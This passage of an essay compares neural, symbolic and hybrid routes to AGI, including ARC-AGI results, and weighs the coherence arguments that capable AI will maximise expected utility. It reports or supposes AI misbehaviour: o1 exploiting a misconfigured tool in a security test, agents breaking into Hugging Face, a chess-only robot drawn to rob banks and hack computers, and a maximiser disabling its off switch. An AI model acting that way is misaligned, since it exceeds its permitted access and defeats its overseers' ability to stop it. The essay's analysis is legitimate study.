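2. A neural network trained on other puzzles estimates which operations the rule is likely to contain. It might give high probabilities to "delete the smallest object", "delete the red object" and "mirror left to right".
3. A search procedure combines the likeliest operations into short programs and runs them. Mirroring alone fails, because the red square is still there. Deleting the smallest object and then mirroring reproduces the second grid exactly, but so does deleting the red object and then mirroring.
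4. The system runs both of these programs on another pair, where the smallest object is green. Only the program that deletes the smallest object gets this pair right.
5. It runs that program on the new grid and submits the result.

The network makes the search practical. With 100 possible operations, there are 100 million four-step programs. If the network narrows the choice to five operations at each step, only 625 remain. The search makes up for the network's unreliability by testing programs against the examples and rejecting those that don't match. But if the network leaves out an operation that the rule needs, the search will never find the right program.

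In AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, the search also helped to train the network. Dwarkesh says in *Eric Jang*, an interview about rebuilding the program, that the search suggests a better action at every move. The network can learn directly from that suggestion, without having to work out which of its many moves won or lost the game.

Marcus thinks the industry has already come round to his view. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he calls Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that advance and says it is not a pure LLM or even pure deep learning. He relies on leaked source code that includes a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, made up largely of if-then conditions. He also counts AlphaFold, AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry and any LLM that can run code as neurosymbolic.

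This is good evidence that useful products contain ordinary code, which hardly anyone disputes. It is weaker evidence that the code is responsible for the abilities people care about. Without the LLM, those 3,167 lines could not write a program. The leaked file is also not enough to establish Marcus's further claim, that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic and not because of scaling. That would require comparing different models with the same code around them, and the same model with different code.

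### Systems without a neural network

Case and Danger built a program called AlexNot to see how well a system could do without a neural network. It searches for short programs that fit a puzzle's examples by changing and recombining candidates, while hand-written pattern detectors suggest where to look. On the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, it solved 13.33%, at a cost of about $0.000035 and 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest with about 24%, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The program search therefore seems to improve on NVARC alone, although the two scores may come from different hidden puzzles.

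AlexNot shows that search alone can solve some unfamiliar problems with very little compute. But it solves only 13% of these puzzles, while most people can solve most of them. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept, and they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

Probabilistic programs are another alternative. They describe ways the data could have arisen, including the role of chance, and infer which description fits best. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum wrote one that treated a handwritten character as a series of pen strokes. Given one example of an unfamiliar character, it picked out a second example of it with an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people. Tenenbaum's group at MIT still works on the approach, but some of its recent work is a hybrid in which an LLM writes the probabilistic programs.

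Something similar has happened to logic-based architectures. Douglas Lenat started the best-known one, Cyc, in 1984. His team entered millions of facts and rules by hand, but Cyc did not reach general intelligence. Ben Goertzel's OpenCog Hyperon, which is still under development, can include neural networks alongside its logical reasoning.

Brain emulation would copy the structure of a brain into a computer. Researchers completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, with about 139,000 neurons, and Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a model that correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and trigger feeding. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. A human emulation would be a neural network in the everyday sense, but its connection strengths would come from measurements of brain tissue rather than from training, so research on which solutions gradient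 descent finds would be of little use for understanding it.

### Sublime's argument against neural architectures

The most direct argument against neural networks as a route to AGI comes from the French computer scientist Jérémie Sublime. In *The AI Race* (2024), he argues that the limits of current systems come from how neural networks work, so bigger or better-trained networks will share them. His definition of AGI is demanding: a system that could surpass people in every intellectual task. Several of his arguments include claims that can now be checked against later systems.

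One argument is that a network's input and output layers are fixed, and that changing them means training again from scratch. Sublime concludes that it is "absolutely impossible" for an AI to connect to systems it was not meant to use. The premise is too strong, because DeepMind's Flamingo had already added image input to a language model in 2022 while leaving the model's existing weights frozen. The conclusion doesn't follow either. A keyboard has a fixed set of keys, but someone can use it to write any program. An LLM's output is likewise limited to text, but if other software runs that text as commands, the model can operate whatever the commands can reach.

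Sublime also argues that gradient-based learning requires a differentiable objective, meaning one whose rate of change someone can calculate, and that many complex tasks don't have one. Reinforcement learning gets round this. Suppose a network gives answer A with probability *p* and answer B otherwise, and a checker awards a reward of *R*(A) or *R*(B). The expected reward *J* and its rate of change are

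$$J = p\,R(A) + (1-p)\,R(B), \qquad \frac{dJ}{dp} = R(A) - R(B)$$

If A is right and earns 1 while B earns 0, the rate of change is 1, so training should raise *p*. The calculation uses the rewards only as numbers, so nobody has to differentiate the checker. In practice, the system tries many answers and estimates the rate of change from the rewards it receives. AlphaGo, one of Sublime's own examples, learned this way from wins and losses.

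His argument about diminishing returns is harder to dismiss. He says that for a fixed problem and a fixed network, each round of training brings less improvement than the last, so progress eventually stops. The scaling laws for text prediction also show diminishing returns. But shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on does, even though some sums, such as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, never exceed 1. Even if there is a limit, it may be above human level, as it was for AlphaGo Zero, which, in Sublime's account, played about 200 million games against itself and became better than any human player. The argument also assumes a fixed network, but developers don't keep the network fixed.

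Sublime's stronger argument was that networks generalise poorly and need enormous amounts of data. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, could not adapt to maps it had never seen, which even weak human players do easily. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with solving a longstanding open problem in mathematics and beating *Pokémon FireRed*. This weakens Sublime's other argument, that the existence of separate systems for games, images and conversation proved that none of them was general.

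A neural network can learn a narrow task without internet-scale data if people give it a suitable structure. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million weights that learned only from ARC puzzles and solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Training and testing took about four hours on one chip. The model scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, and its designers had built in knowledge of how the grids work. Sublime's complaint still holds for LLMs, which are trained on far more text than any person could read.

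Marcus's objection that gradient-based learning has no place for hard rules is also partly right. A network can learn to follow a rule nearly always, but training does not guarantee that the network will never break it. Developers who need that guarantee usually enforce the rule in separate code, as Marcus would recommend.

Even so, Sublime thinks deep learning will very probably remain the dominant AI technology for decades. If he is right about everything, AGI is a long way off and nobody knows what methods it will use. He gives no reason to expect a rival method to produce AGI soon.

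### What ARC-AGI has shown

Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019, when it seemed that both hand-written rules and trained networks would struggle with it. Every puzzle has a new rule, so nobody can write the rules in advance, and a few examples are far too little data for ordinary deep learning. Case and Danger stress that Chollet meant the test to detect a minimum of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems efficiently), not the arrival of AGI.

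Neural networks have since learned to solve nearly all of the original puzzles. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that the model scored 97.5%. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid pairs with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out how each game works and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%.

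These scores depend on how many actions the AI took, not just on how many games it solved. At launch, the score for each level was the number of actions a good first-time human player needed divided by the number the AI needed, squared and capped at 1. If the person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. The formula penalises blind trial and error heavily, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

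| Model | Games | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March 2026) | official test | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (by July 2026) | official test | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (by July 2026) | public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | official test | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | official test | 62.7% | 99.9% |

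OpenAI found that the official harness, the software that passes each state of the game to the model and sends back its moves, discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work the game out again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own harness kept the reasoning and summarised long records, which roughly tripled the model's score.

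The same difference explains the two results for GPT-6 Astra. In the standard harness, as ARC Prize describes it, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points above its best score in the standard harness. It also criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

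The Provider Adapter contains no advice about particular games. It only gives the model a better memory, which human players have anyway. Hand-built harnesses, by contrast, can contain human help. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness made for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

The results weaken the view that neural networks cannot deal with unfamiliar problems. In April 2026, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in the scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The improvement came within months. ARC Prize had also expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they won. But with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels.

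Sceptics can point out that ARC Prize itself does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expects plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks. Sutton or Byrnes could add that Astra is a poor substitute for a system that keeps learning for years, because it kept what it learned about a game in its notes and reasoning, not in its weights. Its score fell sharply when the harness discarded some of this material.

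Marcus also sees the result as a vindication, because he has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade and Astra, a leading system, used them. It wrote itself compact, code-like notes about where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order. One note recorded the turn number and the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. Marcus says nobody knows how robust Astra's ability to use such models is.

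Marcus is right that symbolic models proved useful, but nobody has shown that people had to build them in. The standard harness had no separate logic engine, and the notation was text that the model wrote and later read. In another set-up, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, and Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for moving guards. That system was fully a hybrid, but the model had written the symbolic half. If this is how hybrids usually arise, developers could get Marcus's kind of system by training a neural network and giving it a computer. OpenAI has published little about how Astra works, as Marcus complains, so outsiders can't rule out that it contains unusual components.

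### An LLM with a proof checker

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Suppose an LLM has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. It writes that one number is 2*m*, the other is 2*n*, and their sum is 2*mn*. Lean rejects the last step and returns an error. The LLM tries again with 2(*m* + *n*), and Lean accepts the proof. People wrote Lean's checking rules by hand, and the rules don't depend on how convincing the proof sounds.

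The same method works for software. Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* (November 2026) describes how AI and Lean are helping to automate proofs that programs are correct, which used to require specialists. But Lean can check only the statement it is given. If the statement requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

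The LLM in this example is a neural network, and the LLM and Lean together are a hybrid, so both descriptions are correct. The right description can also change between training and use. If developers train an LLM by rewarding it whenever Lean accepts its proofs, then release it without Lean, the released system is purely a neural network, even though a symbolic program helped shape its weights.

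Even a system made only of weights can be hard to classify. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to write code that set all 5,994 weights of a network for recognising handwritten digits. He did not allow it to fit the weights to data or search for good values. The resulting network has the usual layers and connections, but gradient descent did not produce it. Whether it counts as a neural network depends on whether the definition requires training or only a certain structure.

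Much of the argument between Marcus and his opponents is about words in this sense. Both sides can agree that Claude Code consists of an LLM and a lot of ordinary code, and still disagree about whether to call it deep learning. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.45 to transformative AI built from LLMs alone, 0.2 to some other purely neural system, 0.3 to a hybrid and 0.05 to a system with no neural network. The probability that it will *be* a neural network is then 0.65, and the probability that it will *contain* one is 0.95, because the second figure includes hybrids.

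But hybrids also differ in what determines their goals, whatever we call them. In an LLM that uses Lean to check its work, the network chooses what to attempt, so its training largely determines what the system tries to do. If a hand-written planner chooses the goals and a network only recognises objects for it, an engineer can read the goals in the code, and retraining the network would not change them.

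## The case that capable AI will fit expected utility, whatever it is built from

The prediction that capable AI will maximise expected utility is about the system's choices, and the people who make it think that competent choice has much the same structure whatever the system is built from. They therefore don't have to settle whether an LLM with a hand-written planner counts as a neural network.

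The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this case before deep learning took off. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes tendencies that he expected in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said it didn't matter to him whether a system used neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, because the same pressures act on all of them. His argument combines a theorem about rational preferences with a claim about what happens to agents without such preferences.

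### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions, or axioms, chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. The preferences are between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing is a lottery with only one outcome. Here $L \succeq M$ means that the agent finds *L* at least as good as *M*, and $L \sim M$ means that it finds them equally good. The expression $pL + (1-p)M$ stands for a gamble that leads to *L* with probability *p* and to *M* otherwise. The axioms are:

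- Completeness: the agent can rank any two lotteries, so $L \succeq M$ or $M \succeq L$, or both.
- Transitivity: if $L \succeq M$ and $M \succeq N$, then $L \succeq N$.
- Continuity: nothing is infinitely better or worse than anything else. If $L \succeq M \succeq N$, there is some probability *p* for which $M \sim pL + (1-p)N$.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change their ranking. For any *N* and any *p* above 0, $L \succeq M$ exactly when $pL + (1-p)N \succeq pM + (1-p)N$.

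If all four hold, there is a utility function *u* such that

$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_o L(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o M(o)\,u(o)$$

where *L*(*o*) is the probability that *L* leads to outcome *o*. Only the zero point and the unit of *u* are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

An example with three prizes shows roughly why this works. Suppose the best prize is a car, the worst is winning nothing, and a bicycle is in between. The car has a utility of 1 and winning nothing has a utility of 0. By continuity, some chance of winning the car is exactly as good as getting the bicycle for sure. If that chance is 0.6, the bicycle has a utility of 0.6. In a lottery with a 0.5 chance of the car and a 0.5 chance of the bicycle, independence lets the agent replace the bicycle with a 0.6 chance of the car without making the lottery better or worse. The total chance of winning the car is then 0.5 + 0.5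 × 0.6 = 0.8. Any other lottery over these prizes also reduces to some chance of winning the car, which is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they treated these probabilities as objective chances, like those of a roulette wheel. Leonard Savage and others later extended the result to cases such as a horse race, where the agent has to rely on its own estimates.

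The theorem applies to anything that meets the axioms, including a person, a network or a company. But it gives no reason to expect a real system to meet them. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, conceded that it is hard to argue that an AI with a complicated history must obey a particular list of axioms. He thought it much easier to argue that breaking them puts the AI at a disadvantage.

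### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which violates transitivity. It starts with A and 10 units of money, and it will pay 1 unit to swap any item for one it prefers.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 10 |
| 1 | A and 1 unit | C | 9 |
| 2 | C and 1 unit | B | 8 |
| 3 | B and 1 unit | A | 7 |

The agent preferred what it received to what it gave up in every trade, yet it ends up with the item it started with and 3 fewer units. After two more rounds it has A and 1 unit. No utility function fits these preferences, because *u*(A) would have to be greater than *u*(B), *u*(B) greater than *u*(C), and *u*(C) greater than *u*(A).

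Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a similar example with pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He calls the agent's trading a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy, in this case refusing every trade, would have left it with more of something it wants and no less of anything else. The agent can also lose out without a swindler. Omohundro describes a driver who wastes time and energy going from Palo Alto to San Francisco to Berkeley and back to Palo Alto, always preferring the next city to the present one.

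Other money pumps exploit violations of independence. Yudkowsky adapts the Allais paradox, in which most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires *u*($1m) > 0.9 × *u*($5m). The second requires 0.45 × *u*($5m) > 0.5 × *u*($1m). Doubling both sides gives 0.9 × *u*($5m) > *u*($1m), which contradicts the first inequality.

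To exploit this, an experimenter offers the person a coin toss. Heads pays nothing. Tails pays either a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million, depending on a switch that starts on the certain million. Before the toss, her choice is between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so she pays a cent to move the switch. If the coin lands tails, her choice is between the certain million and the 90% chance of $5 million, so she pays another cent to move it back. She ends up with the same prize as if she had left the switch alone, but has lost one cent on heads or two on tails. This pump is less convincing than the cycle, because someone who looked ahead could refuse to pay the first cent.

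Beliefs can be inconsistent too. Suppose an agent thinks a coin has a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails, and someone offers it 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails in return for one apple. It values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples and accepts, so it loses 0.2 apples however the coin lands.

Yudkowsky presents these cases as illustrations, not proofs. He points to harder mathematics for the general result, especially Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. As he summarises it, any rule for acting on observations either amounts to updating some set of starting probabilities in the standard way, or is dominated by a rule that does.

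### From avoidable losses to a prediction about AI

The coherence argument uses these losses to predict how capable systems will behave:

1. If no combination of utilities and probabilities fits an agent's choices, there are situations in which it will give up something it wants for nothing.
2. A capable agent will avoid such losses, or the process that shapes it will remove them, when the saving is worth the effort.
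3. The more capable the agent, or the more thorough the process, the more of these losses it will find and the more cheaply it will remove them.
4. So the choices of a sufficiently capable agent will approximately fit expected utility, whatever its construction.

The essay *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that no theorem establishes the first premise. The other premises are claims about how agents develop, and Omohundro and Yudkowsky support them in different ways.

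Omohundro's argument relies on self-improvement. An AI that can examine and rewrite its own program can look for every weakness, including ones that nobody has exploited yet, and it has a reason to fix each one because the wasted resources could have served its goals. He adds the important condition that the repair must not use too many resources. If a cycle comes up once in a million decisions and loses 3 units each time, the average loss is 0.000003 units per decision, so a check on every decision that uses more than this would be wasteful. If he is right, we should expect consistency where mistakes are frequent or large, but there could still be a good deal of inconsistency elsewhere.

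Yudkowsky's version doesn't require an AI to rewrite itself. He accepts that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute. But he argues that if a machine is much better than people at achieving its goals, people won't be able to spot where it wastes resources. They will predict it best by assuming its preferences are consistent, even if a more intelligent observer could find the flaws. His claim is about what people can detect, so the machine's preferences could still be inconsistent in ways too subtle for people to exploit.

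### Selection by training and competition

An agent can also become more coherent without noticing its own inconsistencies, if something else removes them. Suppose developers train a network to trade, and its reward is the money it has left while holding A. Going round the cycle once earns 7 and refusing to trade earns 10, so reinforcement learning makes the network less likely to go round the cycle. The network doesn't need the concept of transitivity, and neither would any other system that developers adjusted to earn more reward.

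Markets may have a similar effect after training. Omohundro argues that competitors have an incentive to find and profit from an agent's irrational habits, which pushes the agent to become more rational. A company whose purchasing agent loses 3% of its budget to such competitors has a reason to replace it, and if the company doesn't, its rivals can charge less. He thinks natural selection affects animals similarly.

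But selection removes only the mistakes that come up. Omohundro describes a bird that saw its reflection in the bumper of his family's car, took it for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. Its ancestors had evolved without shiny bumpers, so nothing had selected against this behaviour. A trading network could be just as vulnerable to a cycle that never appeared in its training. Omohundro expected self-improving AI to correct such weaknesses in advance. Training alone doesn't guarantee that, though more varied training leaves fewer gaps.

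AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), by Katja Grace, lists what an agent would need to make itself coherent. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a big enough risk of loss to make fixing it a priority, respond by becoming more consistent, and be able to change its own preferences. Developers could make the change instead, but they would mainly want the system's preferences to match their own, and coherence might add little to that motive. The trading network is an example, because the 7 and the 10 come from the developers' measure of success. Training makes the network waste less by that measure, but this doesn't show that it has acquired consistent goals of its own.

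Grace concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, but nobody knows how strong it is, and it may often be too weak to matter. She also argues that a system under this pressure will probably stay much as it was, with fewer internal conflicts. For example, an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on an exchange rate of twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. It would then pursue its original aims more effectively. She compares the incoherent version to a company that keeps rotating between three chief executives, where one wants to expand into textiles and the next wants to cut everything outside the main business.

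### Why this might outlast any method of construction

Yudkowsky has long used chess to explain how someone can predict what a system will achieve without understanding how it works. A beginner who plays a strong chess program can't predict its moves, because if she could, she would play as well as it does. But she can predict that she will lose, because she knows the program's goal and that it plays much better than she does.

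The history of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, supports this. It used to judge positions with rules that people had written. In 2020 its developers added a neural network, and they later removed the hand-written evaluation. Someone who predicted in 2019 that Stockfish would beat her, and would not give away its queen for nothing, would still have been right after these changes, though she would have needed a new way to predict individual moves if she had been using the hand-written rules.

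However, chess has a known goal. If nobody knows an AI's goal, we learn little about what will happen by predicting that it will succeed. Omohundro answers that some things help with nearly every goal, above all space, time, matter and usable energy. His example is a robot that cares only about chess. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) points out that such a robot could use money for chess books and tutors and would benefit from more computing power, so a harmless-looking goal could motivate it to rob banks and break into computers.

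The general point follows from the definition of a maximiser. Let *S* be the set of plans that an agent can afford with 5 units of money, and *S*′ the set it can afford with 10. If it can leave money unspent, every plan in *S* is also in *S*′, so

$$\max_{a \in S} EU(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in S'} EU(a)$$

The best plan available with 10 units of a resource is at least as good as the best plan available with 5, whether the agent wants to win at chess or cure a disease, and whether it runs on neurons or silicon. But this shows only that extra resources don't hurt if getting them has no downside. Whether a maximiser would rob a bank also depends on what it could lose by trying, how likely the robbery is to succeed, and whether its goal needs the money. An agent that only wants to finish its current game might gain nothing from the money. Omohundro recognised that goals with built-in limits could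 counteract the drive for resources, but he expected the pressure to acquire them to remain.

In a written dialogue in 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because people had reached the moon even though evolution had shaped them for life on the savanna. When Ngo said he was asking about successful predictions, Yudkowsky offered one that explicitly covered neural networks. If developers train "a large blob of layers" until it solves many new problems, he said, it will tend to "value aspects of outcomes with weights, and weight possible paths through time". He added that, by default, it will roughly multiply these weights to divide limited resources between competing plans.

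This was a forecast, and Ngo wanted predictions that had already succeeded. Yudkowsky replied by predicting that people will want some things more than others, think some possibilities more likely than others, and prefer actions that are likely to get them what they want most. Ngo objected that any theory can fit what people already know, and that it is easy to overestimate how strongly such data favours an elegant theory. Yudkowsky said there were only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and that people had already seen the effects of both. Ngo thought this made the lack of successful predictions more serious.

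Ngo's argument is stronger. The Apollo program shows that selection on one set of tasks can produce planning that works on very different ones. It doesn't show that the planners maximise expected utility, and humans are known to give inconsistent answers to the Allais questions.

The two also discussed Yudkowsky's older prediction about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and then uses its new abilities to improve it again. Deep learning had produced powerful systems without it, because developers could make rapid progress by using far more computing power. Yudkowsky said his arguments about self-improvement had not been false, but other things had happened first. Ngo replied that the same could happen with arguments about goal-directed agents. Even if they are right about ideal agents, applying them to real AI requires assuming that nothing else will make them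 less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed that this assumption was necessary and that another surprising revolution was quite possible, but he saw no reason to expect it to bring the particular benefits people hoped for.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case with less mathematics. They argue that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to behave as if it wanted things, because persistence and finding ways round obstacles help with most hard tasks. One of their examples is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a security test, it had to retrieve a hidden file from a server that had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured tool on the test system and used it to start the server with a command that printed the file. This is good evidence that a trained network can be resourceful in a situation its testers did not intend. It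 is weaker evidence that capable AI will fit expected utility, because a system can pursue each task persistently without ranking outcomes consistently across tasks.

### Three claims about utility

People often run together three different claims about AI and utility:

- Storage: the system contains a component that scores outcomes, and this component guides its choices.
- Description: the system chooses as if it were maximising some utility function, whether or not it contains one.
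- Convergence: the description becomes more accurate as systems become more capable.

A system can store a utility function without behaving as the function recommends. If the program that solves the umbrella problem has a bug and prints the worse option, it still contains the right utilities. Yudkowsky gives an example of the reverse, a hospital administrator who refuses to put a price on human life but wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. If he approves everything that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects everything that costs more than $600,000, his choices fit a price of $510,000 or $590,000 equally well, even if he never thought of a number.

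The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent can be described as maximizing expected utility if its preferences already meet the theorem's axioms. An agent has a reason to meet them because doing so protects it from money pumps, which are series of trades that it would accept one by one but that lose it money overall. Selection and self-improvement are ways it might come to meet them. Together these arguments support the claim that capable AI will come to fit expected utility, but they don't show how quickly. None of them requires the AI to store a utility function.

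Omohundro argues separately that an AI that rewrites itself will store its goals as an explicit utility function and protect them. Otherwise it risks changing its goals by accident, and a system that loves books might end up burning them. This argument applies only to systems that modify themselves and can work out what their own goals are. A neural network's goals may be spread across billions of weights, and preserving the weights might be easier than translating them into a formula.

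Describing a system as an expected utility maximiser also predicts nothing unless its possible utility functions are limited. Rohin Shah has objected that any behaviour fits some utility function, if the function can assign the highest value to whatever the agent does. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a traveller who pays an airline and ends up back at home. She looks like the victim of a money pump if only her final location matters, but not if she wanted the trip. A forecaster therefore has to specify in advance which outcomes the system's utility depends on. For Stockfish, the rules of chess define those outcomes.

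The prediction that a maximiser will disable its off switch requires only that its choices fit a suitable utility function, even if that function isn't stored anywhere. But a developer who hopes to find the system's goal and edit it needs the goal to be stored inside the system. It also matters how soon AI systems converge on expected utility, because a system could become transformative while its preferences were still as inconsistent as a person's. Researchers can look for this convergence by testing whether language models' choices become more consistent as the models become more capable.

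## The case against expecting expected utility maximisers

The objection that any behaviour fits some utility function doesn't depend on facts about AI, so it applies to any kind of AI. Other, more practical objections to the coherence argument concern preferences that leave some options unranked, the resources needed to avoid every possible loss, and how training shapes what a network does.

### Any behaviour maximises something

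Rohin Shah raised this problem in 2018, some years before he was first author of Google DeepMind's planning document. Let *h*\* be the complete history of the world that results from a system's behaviour, whatever that behaviour is. Then define a utility function over histories:

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The system maximises *U* because it gets a utility of 1 and could not have got more by doing anything else. The same is true of a robot that lies on the floor and twitches, and of an agent that pays to trade in a circle, since *U* gives 1 to exactly that series of trades.

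If chance affects what happens, the function has to score actions instead, giving one point for each step at which the system follows its own rule of behaviour. This scoring can fail if the system can destroy itself. Suppose a robot's rule is to roll forward for three steps and then drive off a ledge. Following the rule earns 4 points. Stopping at the ledge would lose one of these, but following the rule for ten more steps would then bring the total to 13. So the function also has to withhold all points after any departure from the rule, which makes driving off the ledge the robot's highest-scoring option.

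Economists have a similar result. Zambrano (2005) showed that if an observer sees only a sequence of actions, and knows nothing about the agent's payoffs or beliefs, any sequence could be the choice of someone maximising utility over time.

Shah disputes the inference from "capable AI will maximise expected utility" to "capable AI will be dangerous". People fear maximisers because they expect them to gather resources and protect themselves, but the twitching robot is a maximiser and does neither. Shah also asks what the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would imply in a world without chance, where an AI could predict everything. The axioms about lotteries would hardly matter there, leaving only a requirement to rank outcomes without cycles. It would be strange if that were enough to show that an AI would take over the world. Shah does think people will probably build AI that pursues goals,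 but he bases this on what people want from AI and how they train it.

One way to give the claim some content is to limit what utility can depend on. *A simple toy coherence theorem* limits it to the final state. Suppose a robot can end the day in the kitchen or the garden. At the last step it could always move to the other place, but it always stays where it is. If it is maximising utility, staying in the kitchen implies that the kitchen is worth at least as much as the garden, and staying in the garden implies the reverse. The two must therefore be worth the same, so no utility function that favours either place fits the robot's behaviour.

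This theorem proves that some behaviour is incoherent for any agent that cares only about how things end up. But it doesn't cover uncertainty, and any behaviour is again consistent with maximising utility if utility can also depend on what happens along the way. Shah replies that we first need a reason to expect an AI to care about outcomes rather than, for example, its own sequence of movements.

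Yudkowsky thinks that when developers reward results, training removes wasteful cycles, as in the trading network example, even if those cycles could be optimal under some strange utility function. He cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. He argues that agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to do this. This is a good reply, but it adds exactly the kind of premise Shah asked for, since it assumes that developers will keep rewarding results over long tasks, which no theorem guarantees.

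### Grace's and Fernandez's replies

In her essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but argues that coherence can still change which behaviour is likely, because whether a system is coherent depends on the preferences it actually has and not only on whether an observer could find preferences that fit its behaviour.

She imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. The program could have wanted this series of purchases. But if it has separate tendencies to favour gym access, better memberships and saving money, and weighs them differently each time, then it has reason by its own standards to change itself, and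 its makers have reason to change it too.

Grace compares this to two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy where they are, while the other are arguing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Both cars are standing still, but the second couple will probably drive off once they settle their argument. Similarly, a system that resolves its internal conflicts is unlikely to end up wanting one exact series of twitches.

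Her reply applies only to systems that have something like preferences, which is a large concession. She also notes that humans still answer the Allais questions inconsistently after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure on them to be consistent can't have been overwhelming.

Ronny Fernandez calls Shah's argument technically sound, but thinks the useful question is whether treating a system as a maximiser is the best way to predict it. The shortest program that predicts a robot's steady twitching just prints "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world and then worked out which movement the utility function *U* ranks highest would be much longer, and its predictions would be no better. By contrast, it is far easier to predict a chess program by asking which moves would help it win than by working through its code by hand.

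Shah replied that this test partly measures the observer's ignorance. He said that some of his relatives find it easiest to think of their laptops as having goals, but they don't need to worry about the laptops taking over the world. Fernandez answered that a mouse has goals too, and that a system becomes more dangerous as the optimiser in the best model of it becomes more powerful. Fernandez's test fits ordinary ideas about goals well, but it is less useful for forecasting. To apply it to an unbuilt design, a researcher would first need a good idea of how the system would behave, which is what she wanted to use the test to find out.

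### Preferences with gaps

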